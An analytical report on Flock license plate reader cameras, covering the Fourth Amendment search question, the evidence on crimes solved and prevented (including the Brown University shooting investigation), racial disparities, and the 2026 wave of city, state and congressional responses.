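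Courts also have to decide when the search happens. If photographing the car is the search, police would need a justification for every camera, and hotlists would be open to challenge too. If the query is the search, the cameras can keep running, and an officer needs a warrant only to look through past records. The second approach fits the Baltimore decision and Hill's ruling better, and it is less disruptive.

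In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr argues that courts can be coherent only if they always treat queries of Flock records from public roads as searches or never do. He expects judges to move towards these extremes, although most people would probably prefer something in between. A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below the limit. A rule against combining sightings would be hard to apply, because a detective's job is to connect pieces of information.

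A time limit has similar problems. If a court allowed queries covering less than a week without a warrant, an officer could run five queries of six days each and get 30 days of sightings. The court would have to add these together and decide how to treat queries by different officers or departments. Kagan raised the same objection to a grace period for phone data.

A middle rule could work, though Kerr is probably right that it would be awkward. A court could require a warrant to look up one car's movements across the network, but not to check cameras near a crime around the time it happened. Under that rule, the California officers might not have needed a warrant, but Alaniz would have. The weakness is that the Court found a search in *Chatrie*, which also involved a single place and a short time. Judges who wanted this compromise would have to explain why a car on a public road deserves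 less protection than a phone.

An appeals court could also avoid all these questions in a criminal case by allowing the evidence under the good-faith exception. If it decides them, its ruling will bind only the federal trial courts in its own states. The same query could then require a warrant in Virginia but not in Alabama. That conflict would make the Supreme Court more likely to take a plate reader case.

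## Evidence on crimes solved and prevented, and on who is policed

How much a warrant rule would hinder the police depends on how much the cameras help them. Flock says its cameras aided about 1 million investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Langley made a stronger claim to Gioino, saying that Flock helps solve crimes "that would otherwise go unsolved".

Arguments about the cameras often merge three claims that need different evidence:

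- A camera gave police a lead. A case file can show this if it records that detectives found a sighting and acted on it.
- Police wouldn't have solved the case without the camera. To show this, somebody has to work out what else the detectives had, or compare similar cases with and without cameras.
- Crime fell because of the cameras. This takes a comparison with places that had no cameras but where crime was otherwise heading the same way.

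Flock's totals are about leads. They could include a missing man whose car passed a camera an hour before he drove home by himself.

There is good evidence that plate readers produce leads for police. Los Angeles police used them to help recover hundreds of stolen cars in two months of 2025. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who opposes keeping records on millions of ordinary drivers, accepts that plate readers can play "a valid and important role" in targeted investigations, according to CBS News' *Controversial technology helped investigators track gunman*.

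### The hunt for the Brown University gunman

On 13 December 2025, a gunman killed two students and wounded nine at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Police had video of a man walking near the building before and after the shooting, but they had not identified him or a vehicle.

Three days later, someone alerted their tip line to a Reddit post. The post's writer had seen the man unlock a grey Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental", then back away from it, according to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report Summary* (2026). Detectives went back through their video and found a car that looked like a Nissan Sentra.

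Investigators could then search Flock for a car matching that description. The city's cameras had recorded the car 14 times since 1 December. The police chief, Oscar Perez, said the cameras let his officers "actually get the actual plate, learn that it was a car rental". They narrowed thousands of possible vehicles to two, according to a review summarised in Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026).

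Alamo had rented the Sentra in Boston to Claudio Neves Valente, a former physics student at Brown. Alamo's video from November showed him in the same outfit as the gunman. Police waited to detain him on 18 December, when the car was due back, but he never returned it.

In a second case, someone had shot and killed MIT professor Nuno Loureiro in Brookline, Massachusetts, on 15 December. About 16 minutes later, a Flock camera recorded a Sentra with a Maine plate. No Flock camera around Providence had ever recorded that plate, so detectives investigated whether Neves Valente had swapped plates. A search for the Florida plate alone would have missed this sighting.

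A credit card payment, not the cameras, led police to the storage unit where the hunt ended. Neves Valente had paid $95 to a storage company in Salem, New Hampshire. Police found the Sentra outside at about 5 p.m. on 18 December, and found him inside the unit, dead by suicide. The City of Providence credits federal financial investigators with identifying the storage facility. Boston 25 News omits this step when it reports that the cameras let police track him into New Hampshire. The cameras still helped indirectly, because investigators needed his name before they could look into his spending.

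Flock clearly provided a lead, but police might have solved the case without it. In its review, the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) called the cameras "indispensable" once police had a description of the car. The city hired PERF, and much of the review's information came from the city's own departments. But the Reddit post had already suggested a rental, and police could have asked rental companies about grey Nissans with Florida plates. That would probably have taken longer, which matters a great deal with a killer at large.

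The ACLU of Rhode Island points out that Flock didn't stop the gunman from leaving the state and allegedly killing Loureiro. This criticism is slightly unfair, since police didn't get the tip about the car until the day after Loureiro's death.

A fatal hit-and-run in Providence in 2023 may be a better example of a crime that police wouldn't otherwise have solved. Mayor Brett Smiley says police solved it with a Flock image when there were no witnesses.

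The Brown case is also a good argument for briefly keeping sightings of cars that nobody yet suspects. One of the 14 pictures dates from 12 December, four days before the tip. Police would still have had it under a seven-day retention period, but the 48-hour limit that the ACLU favours would have deleted it unless they had preserved the city's sightings straight after the shooting.

Providence is still arguing over plate readers despite the case. Its city council voted on 3 December 2026 to ban them on city property. Smiley promised a veto, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras, Setting Up Veto Fight* (2026).

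### A higher clearance rate in Providence

Providence police started using Flock in April 2022. They cleared 104 of 156 homicides (67%) from 2012 to 2021, and 35 of 42 (83%) from 2022 to 2026, according to the department's *Automated License Plate Readers*.

At the old rate, police would have cleared 28 of the 42 later cases, so the apparent gain is seven more homicides cleared. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 30. But homicides also fell from nearly 16 a year to about nine, which gave detectives more time for each one. The department says the figures don't show that Flock alone caused the increase in the clearance rate.

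### The study of car theft

The best evidence on whether fixed plate readers reduce crime is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. Defenders of the cameras often cite this preliminary study. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company supplied the installation dates but no funding, and had no role in the design or results.

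Mourtgos and Adams took 216 police agencies that switched on their first Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023, and compared their monthly crime figures with those of agencies without Flock. The method credits the cameras with the difference between two changes:

effect = (change in agencies with cameras) − (change in agencies without).

If thefts fell by 20% in towns with cameras and by 9% in the others, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a fall of 11 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if thefts would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the cameras.

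In the year after the cameras went live, the study estimates that:

- car thefts fell by 11%;
- car thefts fell by 5.2% relative to other property crime;
- the share of car thefts leading to an arrest rose by 15.9%;
- police recovered the typical recovered car six to seven hours sooner, but recovery didn't improve across all stolen cars.

The rise in arrests is small in absolute terms. US police made arrests in only 8.2% of reported car thefts in 2023, Mourtgos and Adams note in City Journal. Raising that rate by 15.9% would bring it to 9.5%, or just over one extra arrest for every 100 reported thefts.

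The study's main weakness is that thefts and arrests had begun to change before the cameras were installed. West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, points out that thefts were already falling compared with the other agencies in the four months before installation, and that arrests were rising in the last three of those months. West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing Norfolk over its cameras, but the numbers come from the study's own appendix.

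The study lists several possible reasons for the early rise in arrests. Some agencies may have tested cameras before the recorded start date, so the cameras could still have caused the rise. Others may have bought cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, and the extra policing could explain part of the change. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The City Journal article mentions the early rise in arrests, but neither it nor Flock's summary mentions the early fall in thefts.

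Agencies may also have bought cameras when theft was unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Flock stresses in its summary that thefts fell most in the places with the worst theft problem. This would happen if the cameras work best there, but also if theft was returning to normal.

The 5.2% figure is more trustworthy because the two groups had similar trends on that measure before the cameras. The two estimates imply that other property crime also fell by roughly 6% (0.89 / 0.948 ≈ 0.94) in the agencies with cameras. Better policing in general could have caused that fall, in which case the 11% overstates the cameras' effect. But the cameras may also have deterred burglars, and then the 5.2% understates it. In a city with 1,000 car thefts a year, the estimates amount to about 50 and 110 fewer thefts.

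The recovery results show the difference between leads and solved cases. In a Flock survey of nearly 700 police agencies, more than 40% of the company's customers said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Yet the study found no overall improvement in recovery. Both could be true if the cameras often find cars that would have turned up anyway. Mourtgos and Adams write that most recovered cars are found by their owners or turn up abandoned or crashed.

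### Earlier trials

Researchers have run randomised trials of plate readers, but with the readers mounted on police cars rather than poles. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly sent patrols with readers to half of 30 crime hot spots in two jurisdictions. They found no detectable effect on car theft.

The Police Executive Research Forum, which later reviewed the Brown case, ran a trial in Mesa, Arizona, with a four-car unit that worked on car theft with and without plate readers. The readers led to more recoveries and arrests, but not fewer thefts. These trials were randomised, so they isolate cause and effect better than the 2026 study does. They are still a poor guide to Flock, because a few patrol cars can't watch a road around the clock as its fixed cameras can.

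### Flock's claim to help solve a tenth of crime

In February 2024, Flock announced that its technology was "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve Anyway* puts that at 700,000 crimes a year.

The claim is hard to believe. Langley has written that over 80% of property crime is never solved, and most reported crime is property crime. If police solve about a fifth of reported crimes, Flock would have had to help with half of the crimes they solved.

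Flock Safety surveyed its customers between April and June 2023, then used a regression to relate their answers and camera numbers to clearance rates. A regression can adjust for differences that the researchers measured, such as department size, but not for unmeasured ones, such as any tendency for departments that buy more cameras to have more motivated detectives.

Flock's employees conducted the study, and two outside academics oversaw it. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he "would have done things much differently" (Koebler, 2024, *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*). Nhan found police departments' data too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. Techdirt objected that Flock controlled both the data and the method (*Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime…*).

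Even if the regression is right, the effect it implies for a typical department is small. Flock reports a 9.1% higher clearance rate "per Flock device per officer", but no ordinary department has a camera for every officer. Providence has 60 cameras and roughly 430 officers, or 0.14 cameras per officer. If the effect scales linearly, Flock's estimate implies an increase of about 1.3% in Providence, far too little to explain the rise in the city's homicide clearance rate.

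### Before-and-after claims

Flock's older marketing credited its cameras with an 80% fall in residential burglaries in San Marino, California, between early 2020 and early 2021. Cyrus Farivar reported in Forbes in 2024 that burglaries there had risen slightly and that serious crime had barely changed. He also questioned similar claims about Fort Worth, Dayton and Lexington.

Percentages like this are unreliable in a small town even when the count is right. A fall from ten burglaries to two is an 80% drop, and it could happen because one burglar was arrested or left town. The pandemic also began during those few months, and people started spending far more time at home.

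In *San Francisco’s New Public Safety Camera Technology Delivering Early Results*, the City of San Francisco credited the cameras with arrests that helped "sustain" lower crime. By then, property crime was already down 33% from the year before, but the city had installed only 100 of its 400 planned cameras, so they can't explain most of that fall.

*Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the advocacy group GrowSF, dates the sharp drop in San Francisco's car break-ins to September 2023, when the city began an operation against organised crews. Thefts from vehicles fell by 78% in San Francisco between 2022 and 2025, compared with 37% across California, which suggests that something local made a difference. The cameras may have helped later, but a citywide total can't separate their effect from that of the police operation.

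### Where the cameras are

In November 2025, a federal judge unsealed a spreadsheet with the locations of 614 plate readers in Hampton Roads, the part of Virginia that includes Norfolk. Using this list, Keener, Finn and Baird (2026) found in *Surveillance Inequality* that mainly Black and high-poverty areas had a disproportionate share of the cameras. They attributed this to wider causes such as weak democratic oversight. The researchers called the implications "disturbing", according to WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026).

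Norfolk's police say they used crime maps to choose their camera sites. Police could place cameras based on crime alone and still watch Black residents more closely, if those residents live where more crime is reported. Comparing neighbourhoods with similar crime but different racial make-up would help show whether race also affects where cameras go.

A map of cameras also doesn't show whom they record. A camera on a main road through a Black neighbourhood photographs commuters from elsewhere and may not record residents who don't own a car.

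### Who gets cited

In Louisville, Kentucky, half of 177 citations linked to the cameras in 2025 went to Black people, who make up about a quarter of the city. Black residents were therefore cited at about three times the rate of everyone else, and a gap that large across 177 citations is not plausibly due to chance.

But the count doesn't show what causes the disparity. If half of the drivers who pass Louisville's cameras are Black because of where the cameras are, officers who treated every driver alike would give about half of their citations to Black drivers, and camera placement would explain the disparity. If only a quarter of the passing drivers are Black, something else must explain it. Black drivers might be on hotlists more often, officers might follow up alerts about them more readily, or rates of offending might differ. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need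 the camera locations, the racial mix of drivers passing them, and the offence and alert that led to each citation.

Bias can also enter when an officer runs a query, because FreeForm accepts descriptions that include race. Providence prohibits using its plate readers for analysis based on race, but the policy isn't evidence that officers comply.

People who live near many cameras face a higher risk of a wrongful stop, because the software could misread their plate each time they drive past one. They may also benefit more if the cameras deter thieves. The car theft study can't show whether these residents benefit more, because it measured thefts by police agency rather than by neighbourhood.

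## How cities, states and Congress have responded

City councils have had to decide whether to keep the cameras even though the evidence on how much crime they prevent is inconclusive. Many have recently decided to drop them, often over concerns about how outsiders might use the data. In August 2026 the council in Oxford, Ohio, voted 6–1 to end its police department's Flock contract, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Councilmember Bill Snavely praised the city's own police but said the council was worried about other departments that could use the city's data.

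Santa Cruz was one of several California cities that learned Flock's national network had their data without officials' knowledge, Michigan Public reported. In response, Flock turned off national lookups for California agencies, blocked them from setting up sharing with agencies in other states, and added filters against immigration queries, according to Fortune (2026). The Santa Cruz council still ended the contract, and the city's eight cameras are no longer in use.

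Conservative towns have also ended their contracts with Flock. In Lago Vista, Texas, which Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, the council voted unanimously to do so, according to Axios. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off the city's cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

### How a city ends its contract

The simplest way for a city to leave Flock is to let its contract expire. The Los Angeles Police Department decided not to renew a contract due to end in June 2026, citing civil liberties and public backlash. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reported the decision, but it may not be final. The department's chief information officer said the department wanted stronger contractual protections and was drafting a new contract. Flock blamed "misconceptions"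 and said it hoped to resume service soon.

A council that doesn't want to wait can end its contract early, as Oxford's did. In Knox County, Tennessee, the contract turned out to be invalid. The county had bought cameras in batches costing $24,990, just below the $25,000 at which purchases typically need further review by the mayor's office.

Denver's city council voted to end the city's relationship with Flock, but the mayor then negotiated a free six-month extension, which didn't need the council's approval. The city stopped using Flock in February 2026 and turned to Axon, a competitor.

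### Cameras that stayed up or came back

Flock owns the cameras, so a city that votes to stop using them usually has to wait for the company to take them down. Verona, Wisconsin, voted in November 2025 not to renew contracts that ran until April and July 2026. The mayor, Luke Diaz, said Flock then ignored several requests to remove the cameras, and a Flock sales team offered the city a new contract. When Flock objected to the city removing the cameras itself, Verona covered them with rubbish bags.

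Flock removed them on 4 February, about two months before the first contract was due to expire, so it wasn't late under the original terms. It also said the cameras weren't running while they remained on their poles. But residents can't see whether a camera is off, so a bag over it gives them a visible sign that it isn't recording. Evanston, Illinois, and Dayton, Ohio, covered their cameras too, according to 404 Media.

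Cleveland's contract expired after a 3–1 vote against renewal, but police kept using the cameras. A police sergeant said the cameras would stay on until at least 15 July, when the council was due to reconsider the contract.

Some cameras have come back. In September 2026, local media reported that Flock had reinstalled plate readers in Grass Valley, California, less than a month after police there ended their contract and removed them. Dayton, Minnesota, found that Flock had put up two cameras after the city cancelled its contract and told the company to stop work. Officials in Littleton, Massachusetts, allege that Flock switched five cameras back on without telling the town. In the first two cases, installers could have been working from an out-of-date list, but cities evidently need to do their own checks of the poles.

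### How many places have left

The longest published count of decisions to end or suspend use of Flock is the *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. It covers terminations, suspensions and non-renewals by cities, counties, sheriffs and other institutions. It dates each decision by the vote or announcement, which may come months before the cameras are turned off. By late August 2026 the group had counted 214 decisions since 2021, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Of these, 165 were from 2026, including 90 from August.

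This is consistent with the totals of about 80 reported earlier in the year, including one from the legal affairs website Lawfare. Common Dreams reported 82 cancelled contracts since 2021, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026. The other 43 were cancelled before 2026, which is close to the 49 on Secure Justice's list. Most of the difference between 82 and 214 therefore comes from the summer, mainly the 90 decisions in August.

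*Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (Zahn, 2026), published on 1 September, cites a Politico count of more than 50 cities and counties that had cancelled or deactivated plate readers so far in 2026. That is less than a third of Secure Justice's 165 for the same months, although Politico's total should have been higher because it included every make of camera. Politico may have stopped counting before the August surge, or left out suspensions and votes that hadn't yet taken effect. DeFlock, the group behind the camera map, also counts all makes and had reached at least 100 cities by 21 August, according to OPB.

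Flock responded that new city partnerships outnumbered non-renewals by about 10 to one in 2026, but it didn't disclose how many customers it had gained. If the ratio applied to all 165 departures on Secure Justice's list, Flock would have signed about 1,650 cities in eight months, roughly a third of the 5,000-odd communities it says use its products. That seems unlikely, because the company later blamed job cuts on slow growth.

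The claim could still be true if Flock counts only expired contracts and leaves out early terminations and suspensions. Earlier in the year, Flock said it was adding seven customers for every one it lost, which sounds like a broader measure. Flock is probably right that more places were joining than leaving. Even the Substack writer cmarmitage, who opposes the cameras, wrote that roughly 800 cities had signed contracts since late 2024, compared with more than 50 that left.

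The 214 departures are about 4% of those 5,000 communities, and not all were about privacy. Guadalupe County cited cost and vandalism, and its sheriff still supports the technology, according to breached.company.

### What state measures control

State laws mostly regulate the records rather than the cameras. California and Illinois limit who police can share sightings with, and New Hampshire requires police to delete sightings within three minutes unless they are needed for a case or match a wanted vehicle. As of August 2026, 13 states required audits. These laws don't stop a city from putting up as many cameras as it wants. cmarmitage criticizes Washington state's Driver Privacy Act for the same reason, and proposes making it a crime for officials to install plate readers without public consent.

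Florida instead restricted where the cameras can go. On 31 August 2026, its transportation department revoked local police agencies' ability to put plate readers on state highways. Police can still put them on city streets, and the order doesn't stop shops from leasing cameras for their own car parks. But highways carry most long-distance traffic, so the order could make it much harder to track a car between cities.

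Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused state funding for Flock cameras in late August. Cities there can still pay for cameras themselves, so the pause matters most to police departments that rely on state grants. Because the Florida and Texas measures came from the executive branch, officials could reverse them without a legislative vote.

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, said he would welcome a bipartisan bill to ban Flock cameras in the state. A ban would stop the cameras from collecting data, which would settle questions about how long the data is kept and who it is shared with.

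### The two bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into Flock in August 2026 and asked it for internal documents. Members of both parties criticised the technology at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 23 September, where Langley declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). Two bills followed within ten days. Both would apply to every company's plate readers, including those of Motorola and Axon, according to *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026).

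Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would allow the cameras but regulate their use. Officers would need written approval before running a query, and supervisors would have to do regular audits. The bill would ban face recognition on the cameras, require encryption and limit retention to ten days. That is longer than the seven-day default Flock now gives new police customers, but a legal limit would also bind existing customers who keep sightings for 30 days.

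The bill would also bar companies and local governments from selling the data to private third parties or sharing it with them, and would exempt drivers' data from public records requests. That would protect people from strangers who want to know where they drive. But if the exemption covers plates in audit logs, it could also stop a woman from discovering that her ex-husband has been looking her up. Victims in Braselton and Milwaukee learned from plates in audit logs that they had been looked up.

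Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act on 2 October. It would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers and let people sue the federal government over violations of their rights. Scripps News' *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (2026) reports that it would also block federal access to the data. That would prevent another pilot like the one Flock ran with Customs and Border Protection, though local officers could still pass sightings to federal agents without being noticed.

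The act wouldn't ban Flock or shut down cameras that a city pays for itself, but it is less clear whether a city that kept them would lose federal money. Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026) describes blocking federal funding "from state and local governments that use this technology". Taken literally, that means a city with locally funded cameras could lose unrelated federal grants, which would put heavy pressure on it to remove them. If the bill only stops cities from spending federal money on plate readers, most could carry on as before.

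Neither bill appears to have come to a vote. Smalley wrote in October that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for a vote after the November elections. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

### Whether changing supplier helps

Some police departments have left Flock and signed with another plate reader company. Axon had a reseller partnership with Flock until early 2025, then launched its own pole-mounted reader, Outpost, according to breached.company. Denver's arrangement with Axon comes with new rules on how long the city keeps data and what it shares with federal authorities.

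When a city changes supplier, its new sightings no longer go into Flock's national network, so a single query can cover less of the country. But Flock's competitors also connect agencies, as Motorola does with its national lookup tool.

A city may not need a new supplier to get better rules, since Flock's customers can also choose a short retention period and refuse to share data. The best reason to switch is that the city doesn't trust Flock to respect its settings. Lynnwood, Washington, could reasonably doubt this after finding that Flock had opened its data more widely than police had authorised. A city that switches for this reason would need a way to check that the new supplier respects its settings.

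Officers can misuse any brand of plate reader. About 92% of the roughly 50 officers in The Washington Post's August count had used Flock, compared with its 82% share of mapped cameras. This is weak evidence that Flock's system is easier to abuse, because reporters and activists have examined its logs much more closely than its competitors'.

The ACLU argues that switching brands doesn't guarantee better protection for civil liberties, and that the best protection is to ban plate readers altogether. Only a ban would remove the records an officer could misuse, but police would also lose the leads they get from those records. Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its Flock cameras in August 2026 and won't replace them, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026).

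Austin, Texas, ended its Flock contract in June 2025. Mayor Kirk Watson, a Democrat, said in May 2026 that plate readers could have helped police more quickly find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree. Nobody can test that claim now, but councils considering a ban have to weigh cases like this one.

### Protest and vandalism

Will Freeman started the DeFlock map in October 2024, and it has since grown into a national campaign. More than 25,000 people registered for its week of protests and educational events in August 2026, according to the organisers. Hundreds protested outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta that month, according to Smalley. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told ABC News that it was the biggest grassroots backlash he had seen in more than 20 years of privacy work.

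Langley once compared DeFlock to terrorists, then apologised. In October he said protesters around the country were "not organic" and that social media posts about Flock had fallen 95% in three months. He suggested the posts fell because somebody had stopped paying for them and because a Russian data centre had been bombed. Even if some of the posts were fake, that wouldn't explain unanimous votes by elected councils in Texas and California.

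Some opponents obstruct the cameras without damaging them. A few times a week, Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, goes to a busy street and uses a roof rake to hold a sign in front of a Flock camera. Others have sawed cameras down, shot them or driven into them. An NPR review of local news, carried by OPB, found vandalism in at least 36 states by August. Langley warned that people encouraged to vandalise cameras may not realise they are committing a felony, and said they should take their concerns to their city council.

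Police in Florida used a 3D-printed decoy camera to catch one man and charged him with three felonies for destroying it. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to reflect the decoy's value rather than a real camera's. Flock has also reportedly protected some cameras by hiding them in the backs of roadside speed signs.

### The effect on the company

Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, before most of the year's cancellations. In October it cut its staff by 18% through voluntary departures, and on 2 December it announced layoffs of about 28% of those who remained. A notice to Georgia labour officials listed 391 job cuts among 1,409 employees, according to ABC News. That leaves about 1,000 people, down from roughly 1,600 before October.

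The company had also cut spending on software, travel and events. It blamed slower growth than expected, and told staff that some of its problems affected the whole industry while others were "specific to Flock". It didn't name police misuse as a cause. Cancellations probably contributed, but a company that hired for rapid growth can run into trouble even while it gains more customers than it loses. New customers may also be smaller than the cities that leave.

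Flock now plans to focus on drones, its fastest-growing product line, and on safeguards for its plate readers and other community safety products. ABC News reports that the drone business will become an independent brand with its own engineering team, but Primack reports that Flock is merging the drone team into a broader products group. According to Primack, Flock also plans to sell technology for the "public good" unrelated to crime.
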